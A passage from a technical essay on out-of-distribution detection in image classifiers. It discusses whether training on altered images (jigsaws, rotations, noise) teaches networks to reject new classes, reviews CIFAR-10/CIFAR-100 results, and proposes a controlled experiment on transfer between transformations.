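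Soft targets address a different problem by training the network to keep most of its confidence when an image of a truck is mildly corrupted. This should reduce false alarms on harmless changes of the same kind, but it doesn't force the network to base its confidence on the truck itself. If the target is 0.90 for light fog and 0.20 for thick fog, the network can estimate the fog's thickness from contrast and lower its confidence accordingly. It would then be no better at rejecting a tractor on a clear day.

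The best evidence that at least some networks learn more than the transformation is that detection of unaltered images from new classes has improved. Wu and colleagues' altered images raised a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on CIFAR-100 by about five points, and Rafiee and colleagues' rotated views raised it by almost four. The CIFAR-100 photographs have not been cut into jigsaws or rotated, and they have the same size and source as the training images, so a network that had learned to detect only alterations or resizing would not have improved on them.

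But the same kinds of training have also lowered AUROC when CIFAR-100 is the training set and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one. Even a gain on new classes doesn't prove that learning to reject altered images caused it, because more varied images can improve a network's features whatever the training target. Techapanurak and colleagues found that corrupted photographs improved OOD detection whether they kept their original labels or were given the uniform target. Showing that rejection caused a gain therefore requires a control that trains on the same altered images with their original labels.

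### Testing transfer between transformations

Existing experiments cover parts of the four-way test. Nearly all of them include untouched new classes, and Khazaie and colleagues also tested CSI on known objects with the training transformation. Some evidence suggests that detection also transfers to other artificial images. The four corruptions in *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* made detection of pure Gaussian noise almost perfect, but noise contains no object, and one of the corruptions was a kind of noise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, transfer was poor even within one kind of outlier: the classifier learned to give low-confidence predictions on noise, but small targeted changes to the noise restored its high confidence.

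None of the groups discussed so far reports all four tests for one network. They omit the informative results for known classes, in which the alteration either does the same damage but leaves a different trace, or leaves the same trace without doing the damage.

An experiment that needs little compute could help answer this question. Researchers could train one network with jigsaws as pseudo-outliers, one with rotated images, one with warped images and one with noise, then test each on familiar objects altered in all four ways. The tests would also include lightly marked images and unaltered images of new classes. For comparison, the researchers would train a copy of each network with the original labels. The alterations would have to do similar amounts of damage, which the researchers could check by measuring how often people still recognise the object. A network that rejected only the kind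 of alteration it was trained on would have learned the transformation.

If the networks that best detected transformations not used in their training were also the best at detecting new classes, researchers could choose training transformations by testing for the first ability, without needing real outliers.
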